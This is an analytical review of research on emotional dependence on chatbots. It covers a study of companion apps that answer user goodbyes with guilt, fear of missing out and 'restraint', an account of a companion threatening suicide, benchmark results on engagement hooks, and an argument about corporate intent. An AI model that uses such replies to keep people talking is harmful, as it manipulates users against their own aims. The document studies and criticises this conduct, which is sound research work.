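If people need a chatbot to feel all right, they should be distressed when it is taken away. Companies sometimes create a natural test of this by shutting down a service or replacing a model. The people affected didn't choose to stop, so they include users who wouldn't have felt ready to volunteer for a trial that required giving up AI.

In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues identified 30 such disruptions and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 of them. They used software to detect language associated with distress and compared how common it was after each disruption with the trend over the previous 90 days. They also took account of changes in unrelated communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

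Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic role-play.

These are changes in what a community posts, and individual users may not have changed as much. A shutdown draws mourning posts from people who rarely post, which makes the average post sadder even if nobody else feels any different. The researchers included shutdowns and other complete losses of access, but they included other changes only if those had provoked documented complaints. Their average therefore describes changes that upset people, and a typical software update probably has much less effect.

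GPT-4o is the best-known case. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, after they protested, and later announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Some of them begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it. Others tried to build their own copies at home by training them on the original.

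A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. These reactions are evidence that some people were emotionally dependent, but not that they used the chatbots compulsively.

Researchers would need to know what users wanted before OpenAI removed GPT-4o to tell grief from compulsion. A man who was glad to talk to it for half an hour each evening and now misses it is grieving, but one who had tried four times to quit might feel relieved that it's gone, even while he craves it.

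What people do after losing a companion could also help distinguish grief from compulsive use. Someone grieving for a particular companion may not accept another chatbot, while someone hooked on the activity may soon spend just as long on a different app. By that standard, the homemade copies look more like grief. But someone who is hooked may also insist on one companion, just as a smoker who can't quit may insist on a favourite brand.

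OpenAI could learn much from its own records about whether daily GPT-4o users moved to another model, used ChatGPT less or stopped using it. Reddit posts can't show this, and Do and colleagues followed each community for only 14 days after the disruption.

### Do addiction scales measure the right thing?

Most attempts to measure chatbot addiction draw on research into older problems, such as gambling, gaming and heavy internet use. One widely used model, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six components: preoccupation, conflict, relapse, withdrawal, mood change, and tolerance (needing more and more to get the same effect). Researchers turn symptoms like these into statements, ask people how much they agree, and average the answers.

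Formal diagnoses of gaming disorder require more than a high average. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, requires at least five of nine criteria within a year. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, requires impaired control, growing priority given to gaming over the rest of life, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. There is no agreed definition of compulsive chatbot use.

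Some critics reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" altogether. According to Shen and colleagues, these critics object that there is too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or becoming unable to function. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) are among those who warn against treating ordinary behaviour as a disorder.

A scale could mistake enthusiasm for compulsive use. One item on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, is about becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot. Someone reading a good novel can also be fully absorbed in it, think about it at work and read it to cheer herself up. If the scale adds together enough items like these, an enthusiast with no wish to stop could score as high as someone whose life is falling apart.

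Shen and colleagues reply that ignoring real problems also does harm, and the Reddit accounts in their study include some from people who couldn't stop and whose work or studies suffered. These accounts are good evidence that compulsive chatbot use exists, but they don't validate the scales, because a high score still doesn't show that a person has the problem.

Dependence scales can also miss people who say they are dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. Of the 290, 74 agreed that they were dependent on the chatbots. Yet this group's overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every AI dependence scale in the survey.

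The likely reason is that they meant something different by dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. The others mostly described using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over their homework, coding or decisions. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may truthfully say she depends on it and still disagree that she couldn't bear to lose it. The finding is a good reason to be careful with the word "dependent", but it doesn't show that the scales fail for companion users.

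In the same survey, people who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more, but session length didn't clearly differ between the groups. A company that looked only for long sessions would have missed them. Of 15 design features, only the chatbot's tendency to validate users' thoughts and feelings differed clearly between the groups in how much people said it had influenced their use. Training on user approval could easily strengthen that tendency, though people may be wrong about why they use something.

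Nguyen and colleagues try to avoid the problem with scales by looking at what people do in conversation and counting signs of overreliance separately from signs of harm. They define overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. In 114 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users, they found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63%, but visible harm in 10.5%.

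The first figure counts every conversation with at least one relevant message, and about 90% of the users' messages contained nothing of the kind, so it does not show that most of these people were overreliant. The second figure may be too low, because a transcript shows a missed shift or a sleepless night only if the user mentions it.

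## Outside tests of how chatbots behave

Users' reports and donated chats come only from people who volunteer them. But researchers can test chatbots from outside, without any company's cooperation, by sending the same message to several of them hundreds of times each and comparing the replies. These tests provide good evidence of how a chatbot behaves, but much weaker evidence of why it behaves that way.

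### Two hundred goodbyes to each app

The best-known test of this kind looked at what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. A company can therefore use a goodbye to tell that someone is about to leave, and the people who have talked most are the most likely to say one.

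The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. They classed as manipulative 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

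The manipulative replies fell into six groups, for which Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives examples:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Guilt over neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Offering to show the user a selfie | 16% |
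| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; with Flourish included, the average is 31%. Both averages cover a wide range of conduct, including remarks like "You're leaving already?" that a friend might well make at the end of an evening. The study didn't compare the chatbots with people. Restraint, which is harder to excuse, appeared in about 5% of replies from the five apps other than Flourish. The abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells", although software conducted the conversations and nobody was leaving.

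### Do these replies keep people talking?

To find out, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Everyone then sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the average results from both:

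| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt over neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics worked. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but this sounds larger than it is because at least three quarters of the people who got a neutral reply sent nothing more. Measured in time, the largest effect was about 80 seconds.

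People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The fear-of-missing-out reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing, worked by making them curious. When the researchers repeated this part of the study with 1,160 people, the reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Anger led people to send more messages, often to object, but didn't explain the extra time they spent. Guilt had no detectable role, though it might have one with a companion that someone has known for months.

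The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One kept reassuring the chatbot while trying to leave.

In this small-scale case, use rose without any rise in enjoyment, but that is far from compulsive use. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue, and nobody checked whether they would have come back the next day. If a chatbot had "one more thing" to say every night, its users might lose some sleep, or they might learn to ignore it.

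The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Guilt and restraint made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out, which kept people longest, had no clear effect on any of these. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this tactic. They did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently not enough to put them off the app. In a later summary of the work, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

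A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to remove the arm-grabbing messages and keep the "one more thing" messages. User complaints may end the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

Crude tactics haven't disappeared, though. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and begged for their love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so these cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

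### Scores for current models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test messages with rules for scoring the replies, usually applied by another language model. Two papers introduced benchmarks to this area. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for six kinds of manipulative design, including user retention. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 prompts, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

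The most useful recent results come from *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which scored 26 models on nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for). The others cover behaviour such as flattering users, claiming to have emotions and failing to say that the chatbot is an AI when someone treats it as a person.

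| Model | Share of checks in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | about 34% |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 67.3% |

The first four models came out in September 2026. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement between versions.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use. The test messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but about two thirds were rewritten, and Huang and colleagues kept only those that had led at least one older model to break a rule. A model with a low total may still use engagement hooks, since avoiding them is only one of the nine rules. Taken together, the models most often failed by not disclosing that they were AI and by offering themselves as a replacement for human company.

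Another benchmark gives a much bleaker result. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that ten models solicited continued engagement in all but 1.7% of emotional conversations. Each model goes through six test scenarios once for each behaviour, so 1.7% is one conversation in 60. These are stress tests in which a simulated user pressures the model. Because nearly every conversation fails, the measure also can't distinguish a model that asks a kind follow-up question from one that pleads with the user to stay.

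Tests of single messages can miss behaviour that depends on the earlier conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, simulated users who ended up disclosing equally personal things by different routes. The models' replies depended on the route, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. For several behaviours, the models differed from human supporters most consistently when users became less open again. A goodbye is also a kind of withdrawal, so it may be a particularly good moment to test.

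A longer history with a user doesn't necessarily make a chatbot clingier. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that over four weeks GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

### Features anyone can see

Chatbot replies are only part of a companion app. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, went through five popular apps in November 2025, screen by screen, before and after paying for a subscription. These are some of the features they found:

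| Feature | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rewards, similar to the streaks in other apps | Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day | Designers |
| Affection levels | The same three apps track the "relationship", and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" | Designers |
| Paid closeness | Paradot tells users that a character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade before they can see them | Designers |
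| Messages the chatbot sends first | Linky sends large numbers of them, and it can be unclear whether a person or an AI character wrote them | Designers decide whether to allow them; a model can write them |
| Pleas to stay | Nomi replied to a user who was leaving that it would miss them deeply | Instructions, training or both |

Linky puts a daily reward on its subscription screen, a feature that someone had to build because language models don't learn to do this in training. But it isn't always clear whether a chatbot's behavior comes from the app's design or from the model. Of 171 examples of humanlike presentation, Rauh and colleagues traced 67 to the interface and 84 to the model's output, and couldn't determine the source of the other 20.

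How often a chatbot messages users first can depend on both its training and the rules that filter its output. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), one companion system generated about 56,000 unprompted messages, but a filter let through only 441. One of the filter's rules held messages back late at night. A company that wanted more late-night use could delete that rule without retraining the model.

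Designers can also tune the features they build, for instance by writing ten notifications and keeping the one that brings most people back.

### Four origins of one goodbye

Suppose a companion answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" There are at least four ways it could have come to do that:

| Origin | How it could produce the reply | What a tester could try |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The company told the chatbot to discourage people from leaving | Run the same model without the instruction |
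| Training on feedback | People kept talking after such replies, so training made them more common | Compare the model before and after that training |
| User-made character | The person who created the character described it as needy or jealous | Enter the same description in several apps |
| Imitation of human dialogue | The model learned from text in which people beg each other to stay | Test the model before any chatbot training |

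De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their results. More than one could apply, since a jealous character may cling more if training has already made the underlying model affectionate.

Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes a test of 15 models, two thirds of which became harmful when given simple instructions to disregard people's wellbeing. According to Built In, most behaved safely by default. A model's good score therefore gives little assurance about an app that instructs it to act as a possessive girlfriend.

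Flourish scored zero in 200, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 2%, and imitating human dialogue therefore doesn't make clinging inevitable. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that design intent matters. That is plausible, but Flourish may differ from the other apps in its model, training and instructions, and the comparison can't show which of these explains the result.

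Replika's 31% can't come from characters made by other users, because each account has a single companion that the company supplies and the user customises. User-made characters could explain the figures for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers chose popular characters at random. Feedback could still play a part there, because Rauh and colleagues found that three apps display how much people use each character and reward users who create popular ones. If needy characters hold people's attention longer, they may become more prominent even if no one trains a model on that attention.

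Chai's result is a problem for the simplest theory, that tuning chatbots for long conversations makes them reply manipulatively when users say goodbye. Chai had tuned for long conversations by 2023, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that gave any manipulative replies. Its methods may have changed since then, and the other companies may tune even harder, but the ranking still doesn't support the theory.

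Comparing versions of a model is more informative than comparing apps. Huang and colleagues sent their test messages with no system prompt, so neither a companion app's instructions nor a user-made character can explain the results. The fall from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 therefore probably reflects changes to the model, including its training. It doesn't show whether user feedback caused Grok-3's high rate.

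A better comparison would start with the base model, which is the language model before a company trains it to be a chatbot. Suppose the base model replies to 10% of test goodbyes by urging the user to stay, the tuned model to 30%, and the finished app, with its instructions, to 35%. Imitation could then account for the first 10%, and most of the rest would have appeared with tuning. A tester would have to give the base model the conversation as a script to continue, since it hasn't learned to act as a chatbot.

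Outsiders can run this test when a company releases both versions of its model, but most companion apps don't even reveal which model they use. The test also wouldn't show whether users' feedback caused any difference between the versions, because tuning usually mixes that feedback with the judgements of hired annotators and examples written by staff. Isolating the effect of users' feedback requires copies of a model that differ only in their use of it, like the ones Meta trained for its hearts test.

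## What "deliberate" can mean, and what would tell it from a side effect

Training can produce a behaviour that nobody at the company wanted. When Meta tuned its assistant on users' heart reactions, the tuning plainly made it say goodbye more often, though nobody had asked for that. So tracing a chatbot's "Please don't leave, I need you!" to user feedback wouldn't show whether the company meant its users to become dependent.

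Asking whether dependence came about "by design or by accident" also leaves out most of the possibilities. A company can relate to its users' dependence, whether that means compulsive use or emotional dependence, in at least four ways:

| The company | What it wants | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks dependence | Users who can't do without the chatbot | A manager asks for a character that people can't fall asleep without, because such people never cancel |
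| Accepts dependence | More use | A researcher warns that a new version will leave about 1% of users unable to cut down, and the company releases it anyway |
| Never checks for dependence | More use | The company tunes for return visits for three years without asking a single user whether they wish they used the app less |
| Doesn't foresee dependence | Satisfied users | The company tunes a homework helper on star ratings, and some students start talking to it all night |

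A company can move from one row to another because of what it learns, even if it doesn't change how it tunes its chatbot. Suppose the support staff of the homework company have read 300 emails from sleepless students, and the company goes on tuning as before. It now accepts dependence that it once didn't foresee. A single email wouldn't be enough, and any company needs time to investigate. But companies revise their chatbots often. Meta's character team, for example, produced a new version about every six weeks. A company that learns something troubling will therefore soon have to decide whether to keep tuning the same way.

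### Intending and foreseeing

Philosophers usually separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Only the first needs the civilians to die for his plan to work. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would not be permissible to cause it as a means to the same good.

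A company that accepts dependence for the sake of engagement resembles the pilot who attacks the military target. That alone doesn't excuse the company, because the doctrine also requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm. A doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying she only meant to relieve the pain. People who foresee a harm should also try to reduce it and look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must be willing to give up some of the benefit to do so, which for a chatbot company would mean giving up some engagement.

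Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for telling a means from a side effect in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They designed it for AI systems, but it works for companies too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would want the fire just as much if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy her car.

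More exactly, someone who does *a* intends an outcome *o* if there is an alternative *a*′ for which

E[*U* from *a*] ≤ E[*U* from *a*′, with *o* fixed as *a* would have left it]

where E[*U*] is how well they expect things to go by their own lights. When several outcomes together gave them their reason, the test fixes all of those at once, but no outcome that makes no difference to the result.

Suppose a tuned chatbot earns a company $12 a month per user and an untuned one earns $10. Now suppose users became just as dependent on the untuned one. If it still earned only $10, the extra $2 came from something else, such as better conversations, and the dependence was a side effect. If it earned $12, the dependence brought in the extra $2. A company that knew this and tuned the chatbot to get that money intended the dependence as a means, even if it regretted the dependence, just as a surgeon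 can regret an amputation she intends.

For users' dependence to be deliberate, the company has to know about it, because intention depends on beliefs. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. A company that believes people return because they enjoy themselves doesn't intend their dependence, even if they actually return because they are dependent. If it then finds out and keeps the tuning because of the income from people who can't stop, it is doing more than accepting a side effect.

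The distinction can also become too fine to matter. Suppose a company sends extra notifications to people who have deleted its app twice and set themselves a daily limit. It could claim that it intended only for them to open the app, and that breaking their resolution to cut back was a side effect. But they can hardly do one without the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

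We also have reason to distrust our own reactions. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people said he had harmed the environment intentionally when the programme did harm, but most said he hadn't helped it intentionally when the programme did good, even though his attitude was the same. We seem more willing to call an effect intentional when we disapprove of it, so being appalled that a chatbot is clingy is poor evidence that somebody designed it to be.

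### Whose intention?

Bob is one person, but a chatbot company may have thousands of employees. An engineer chooses next-day retention as the tuning target because it is easy to measure. A colleague releases whichever version scores best. Someone in customer support reads messages from users who can't stop using the chatbot, but doesn't know the target. Each of them may be acting reasonably, and no one both knows about the dependence and controls the tuning.

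When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operator had been sloppy at every level, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organisations can be responsible in their own right, over and above their members. To be an agent, an organisation needs something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on both. A chatbot company's reports, targets and releases arguably meet these three conditions.

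List adds that a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements, must control its choices, and must have the relevant information or "at least reasonable access" to it. A company that never checks its users for dependence can't easily use the last condition to deny responsibility, because it could have surveyed them.

People who think only individuals can be responsible may reply that some disasters are nobody's fault, and List agrees that an unexplained shortfall of blame doesn't prove the organisation is guilty. In his example, pedestrians who accidentally cause a stampede are not a responsible group. Unlike them, a company has targets and a procedure for making decisions.

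In *'Systems Intentionality'*, the legal scholar Bant (2024) proposes looking for a company's state of mind in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. Bant's *Catching the Corporate Conscience* contrasts this with the traditional search for a guilty individual. *Corporate Evil* uses the same theory to challenge the familiar excuse that wrongdoing was just "a problem with the system".

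Slingshot kept whichever system prompt most improved next-day retention. By Bant's reasoning, it intended to increase retention, whatever its employees privately cared about, but it also deserves credit for its safety and sycophancy checks. This reasoning is less useful for distinguishing a company that accepts dependence from one that never checked whether users became dependent, since both could follow the same procedure.

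### Can a chatbot intend to keep someone talking?

If a chatbot learns clingy behaviour that nobody asked for, perhaps the intention belongs to the chatbot. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A system may never learn the behaviour that its training rewards, and it may also do something manipulative by chance.

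Ward and colleagues suggest testing whether a system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. They told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get them an ambulance.

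Someone could try the same test on a companion app by sending 200 ordinary goodbyes and 200 in which the user promises to return in five minutes and stay all evening. If the pleas to stay disappeared from the second set of replies, the chatbot would be responding to the prospect of losing the user. But a model that only imitates human dialogue would probably do this too, since people don't beg a friend to stay when she is coming right back.

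The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look suspicious.

The company's intention is separate from any intention we attribute to the chatbot. A company could write the clinging lines itself and have a model recite them, or it could unknowingly release a model that schemes to keep people talking. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. The concept is still useful, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses it to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents. A company could be forgiven for missing one strange reply in a million, but it could have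 found a systematic pattern by testing.

### Purposes that nobody planned

Some website tools run A/B tests and install the winning design automatically, so the owner never has to look at it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) uses this example from the designer Harry Brignull to show how a business can end up with a manipulative design that nobody chose.

Such a design can still have a purpose in the sense that a heart does. Nobody planned hearts, but they are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and passed them on. The thumping noise hearts make is a side effect, because it didn't help any animal survive. In the same way, if a company keeps a clinging reply because it lengthens sessions, then the reply is for lengthening sessions, even if software selected it and no employee has ever read it.

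Dependence is part of that purpose only if it is what lengthens the sessions. If people stay longer because the conversation has improved, and a few happen to become dependent, dependence is more like a side effect.

Unlike intention, this kind of purpose doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A companion app could keep people by making them dependent even if everyone who works on it thinks its users are having fun. The app would then work by hooking people, even though no one designed it to do that.

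### Manipulation without a manipulator

Several well-known theories of manipulation fit this situation badly. According to one, manipulators intend to trick people into a false belief or an inappropriate desire or emotion, but the owner of the automated website doesn't intend to trick anyone. Another theory defines manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk objects that when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, buyers can know exactly why she did it and still be swayed. Companies also manipulate customers openly when they make a subscription exhausting to cancel.

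In Carroll and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Klenk drops the need for any conscious aim. On this "indifference" view, influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the method wasn't chosen to show people reasons. "Meant" can refer to what a design is for as well as to what anyone plans. A goodbye that ends with "I want to say one more thing" is manipulative on this view if the app uses the line because it works, whether or not there is anything more to say.

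Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to show the user reasons. For someone leaving at midnight before an exam, that might be a plain "good night", which is clearly different from "Please don't leave, I need you!"

Much of what people want from a companion, though, has little to do with reasons. A widower who says he misses his wife doesn't want an argument, and a comforting reply would also fail the comparison. Klenk acknowledges that generative AI might be manipulative by definition, which would make the label useless. A better test for companions might be whether someone who cared about the user's own aims would have chosen the same reply. That person would comfort the widower and let the student go to bed.

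Even with a perfect theory of manipulation, we wouldn't know whether a company's users are dependent, or whether the company wants them to be. A person may become unable to cope without a chatbot that is honest, patient and available all night, while a chatbot's manipulative goodbye may delay someone by 80 seconds and have no further effect.

### Five tests

Since a company's intentions are hard to observe directly, it helps to know what evidence would count. These questions are about what a company did, so the answers don't rely on its own description of its motives:

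| Question | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
| What did the objective reward? | If it rewarded return visits, the company wanted more use. This doesn't show that it wanted dependence, unless it singled out people who were trying to leave. |
| Does the behaviour vanish when the company removes the signal? | If so, the signal produced it and nobody had to plan it. If not, the cause is something else, perhaps a written instruction. |
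| Would the feature survive if it didn't raise use? | If not, raising use is what the feature is for. If so, the company has another reason to keep it. |
| Did the company reject a safer option, and why? | Rejecting it because people would use the product less shows that the company put use first. Rejecting it because the replies became useless shows much less. |
| What did the company do after discovering the effect? | Carrying on shows acceptance. A fix that costs the company engagement is strong evidence that it didn't want the effect. |

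A company's public statements can help show what it is aiming for, but they rarely show that it intends compulsive use. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) infers from Replika's description of its product that the aim is an "actual emotional connection" with an artificial friend who seems real. That is evidence that the company wants people to become attached, which is different from wanting them to be unable to leave.

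The question about survival can be asked about dependence as well as use. Suppose a company releases a new version only if it keeps at least 10 more users per thousand after a month, and the latest one keeps 30 more. In a survey of everyone in the A/B test, people who have tried to quit and failed account for 25 of those 30. Without them the gain would be only 5 and the company wouldn't have released the version, so its release depended on people who couldn't stop, whether or not anyone had noticed. If they accounted for only 5 of the 30, the company would have released it anyway, and their dependence would look more like a side effect.

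A company could do this calculation with one extra survey question. If the company did so and released the version anyway, it would be hard to argue that the dependence was unintended.

### Applying the tests to Chai

Chai is the easiest of the three cases to classify because its researchers stated their aim. Irvine and colleagues set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention", and they trained the reward model on whether people kept talking. Conversations were shorter without the reward model. But the live tests compared how much people used the chatbot, not what it said, so we can't tell whether the reward model made it clingier, more flattering or simply better at telling stories.

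Chai's procedure also selected reward models for raising use. Irvine and colleagues describe a rule that a reward model had to beat the previous best on conversation length to advance to the thirty-day retention test. They evidently made exceptions, since the model trained on requests for a different reply barely lengthened conversations and still got a retention test. A change that made people happier but didn't affect how much they used the app would have had little chance of being selected on either measure.

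There is less evidence about safer options. Chai trained its chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it "bland and uninteresting". Chai put entertainment first, but nothing suggests the bland version would have been safer.

The researchers said they believed that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back. If they really believed this, they intended engagement, not dependence. But Kleinberg and colleagues had pointed out the year before that long sessions can also mean people are failing to stop, and the thirty-day test didn't distinguish between the two. On the published evidence, Chai in 2023 belongs with the companies that wanted more use and never checked for dependence. Evidence that someone there had warned about dependence would move Chai up the table.

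### Meta's hearts

Han and colleagues describe their aim as user satisfaction and call hearts only a proxy for it, which would put Meta among the companies that want satisfied users. But they chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely associated with retention. A ten-point rise in the share of replies that earned a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They also count retention and engagement as measures of satisfaction. A team that measures satisfaction this way can end up pursuing engagement without deciding to.

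The version with no weight on hearts said "bye" about a quarter as often as the most heavily tuned version. Tuning on hearts therefore produced most of the heavily tuned version's goodbyes, although nobody had planned them.

Meta's researchers treated the goodbyes as a fault, even though they earned hearts. They wrote that such "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they tune for hearts, and they judged that the lower weight struck a healthier balance. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but left this for later.

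However, unnecessary goodbyes end conversations, so a company that cared only about engagement would want to remove them too. Removing them is therefore weak evidence of Meta's priorities. We could be much more confident that Meta put users first if it had found a fault that kept people talking, such as a chatbot ending every reply with a cliffhanger, and removed it despite the loss in use.

The hearts test therefore best fits a company that wanted satisfied users and didn't check whether they became dependent. It's debatable whether Meta could have foreseen dependence, but hearts rose most when people used the assistant for company, which hinted at where to look. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as future targets. If Meta tuned directly for retention, it would have the same kind of objective as Chai, and many more warnings about the risks have now been published.

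### The farewell replies

The clinging goodbyes look the most deliberate of the three cases, but we know the least about how they arose. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the companies make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and so benefit when people stay. The replies also appeared after only four exchanges, which suggests that they are normal behaviour for these apps and don't depend on a long relationship. But a financial motive doesn't show that the companies planned the replies, and normal behaviour can come from training or imitation as easily as from an instruction. The researchers leave open whether the designers even know how common these replies are.

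Outsiders can't see what the companies rewarded, or remove a training signal to see what happens. But the mix of tactics hints that the companies didn't carefully tune their chatbots' goodbyes to hold people. In the researchers' experiment, appealing to fear of missing out ("one more thing") kept people more than twice as long as complaining that they were leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), and neither made them clearly more inclined to quit the app. Careful tuning would presumably have favoured fear of missing out, yet the apps used it less than half as often as the complaints. Some chatbots even described grabbing the user's arm, which made people in the experiment much keener to quit.

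That looks more like chatbots repeating what needy characters say in fiction than a skilled designer's work. But this is weak evidence, because the figures combine five apps, and one company could have planned its chatbot's goodbye messages while another had never read the ones its chatbot sends. A company could also have planned the messages badly.

The study named the apps in 2025, so their owners have had more than a year to read it. A researcher could check whether the apps have changed by sending each one another 200 goodbyes. If PolyBuzz still replied manipulatively to most of them, it would be hard to believe that its owner minded. If the arm-grabbing had disappeared but "one more thing" had become more common, that would suggest the company had learned from the study which tactics work. Either result would suggest that the company accepted manipulation that delays people by a minute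 or so, but we would still need evidence that it knew about dependence.

### Should we ask about intent at all?

None of the three cases allows a confident answer about intent, and some people would say we shouldn't need one. A person still typing at three in the morning is no better off if nobody intended it. And if we blame only the companies that know about dependence, companies can avoid blame by not looking for it.

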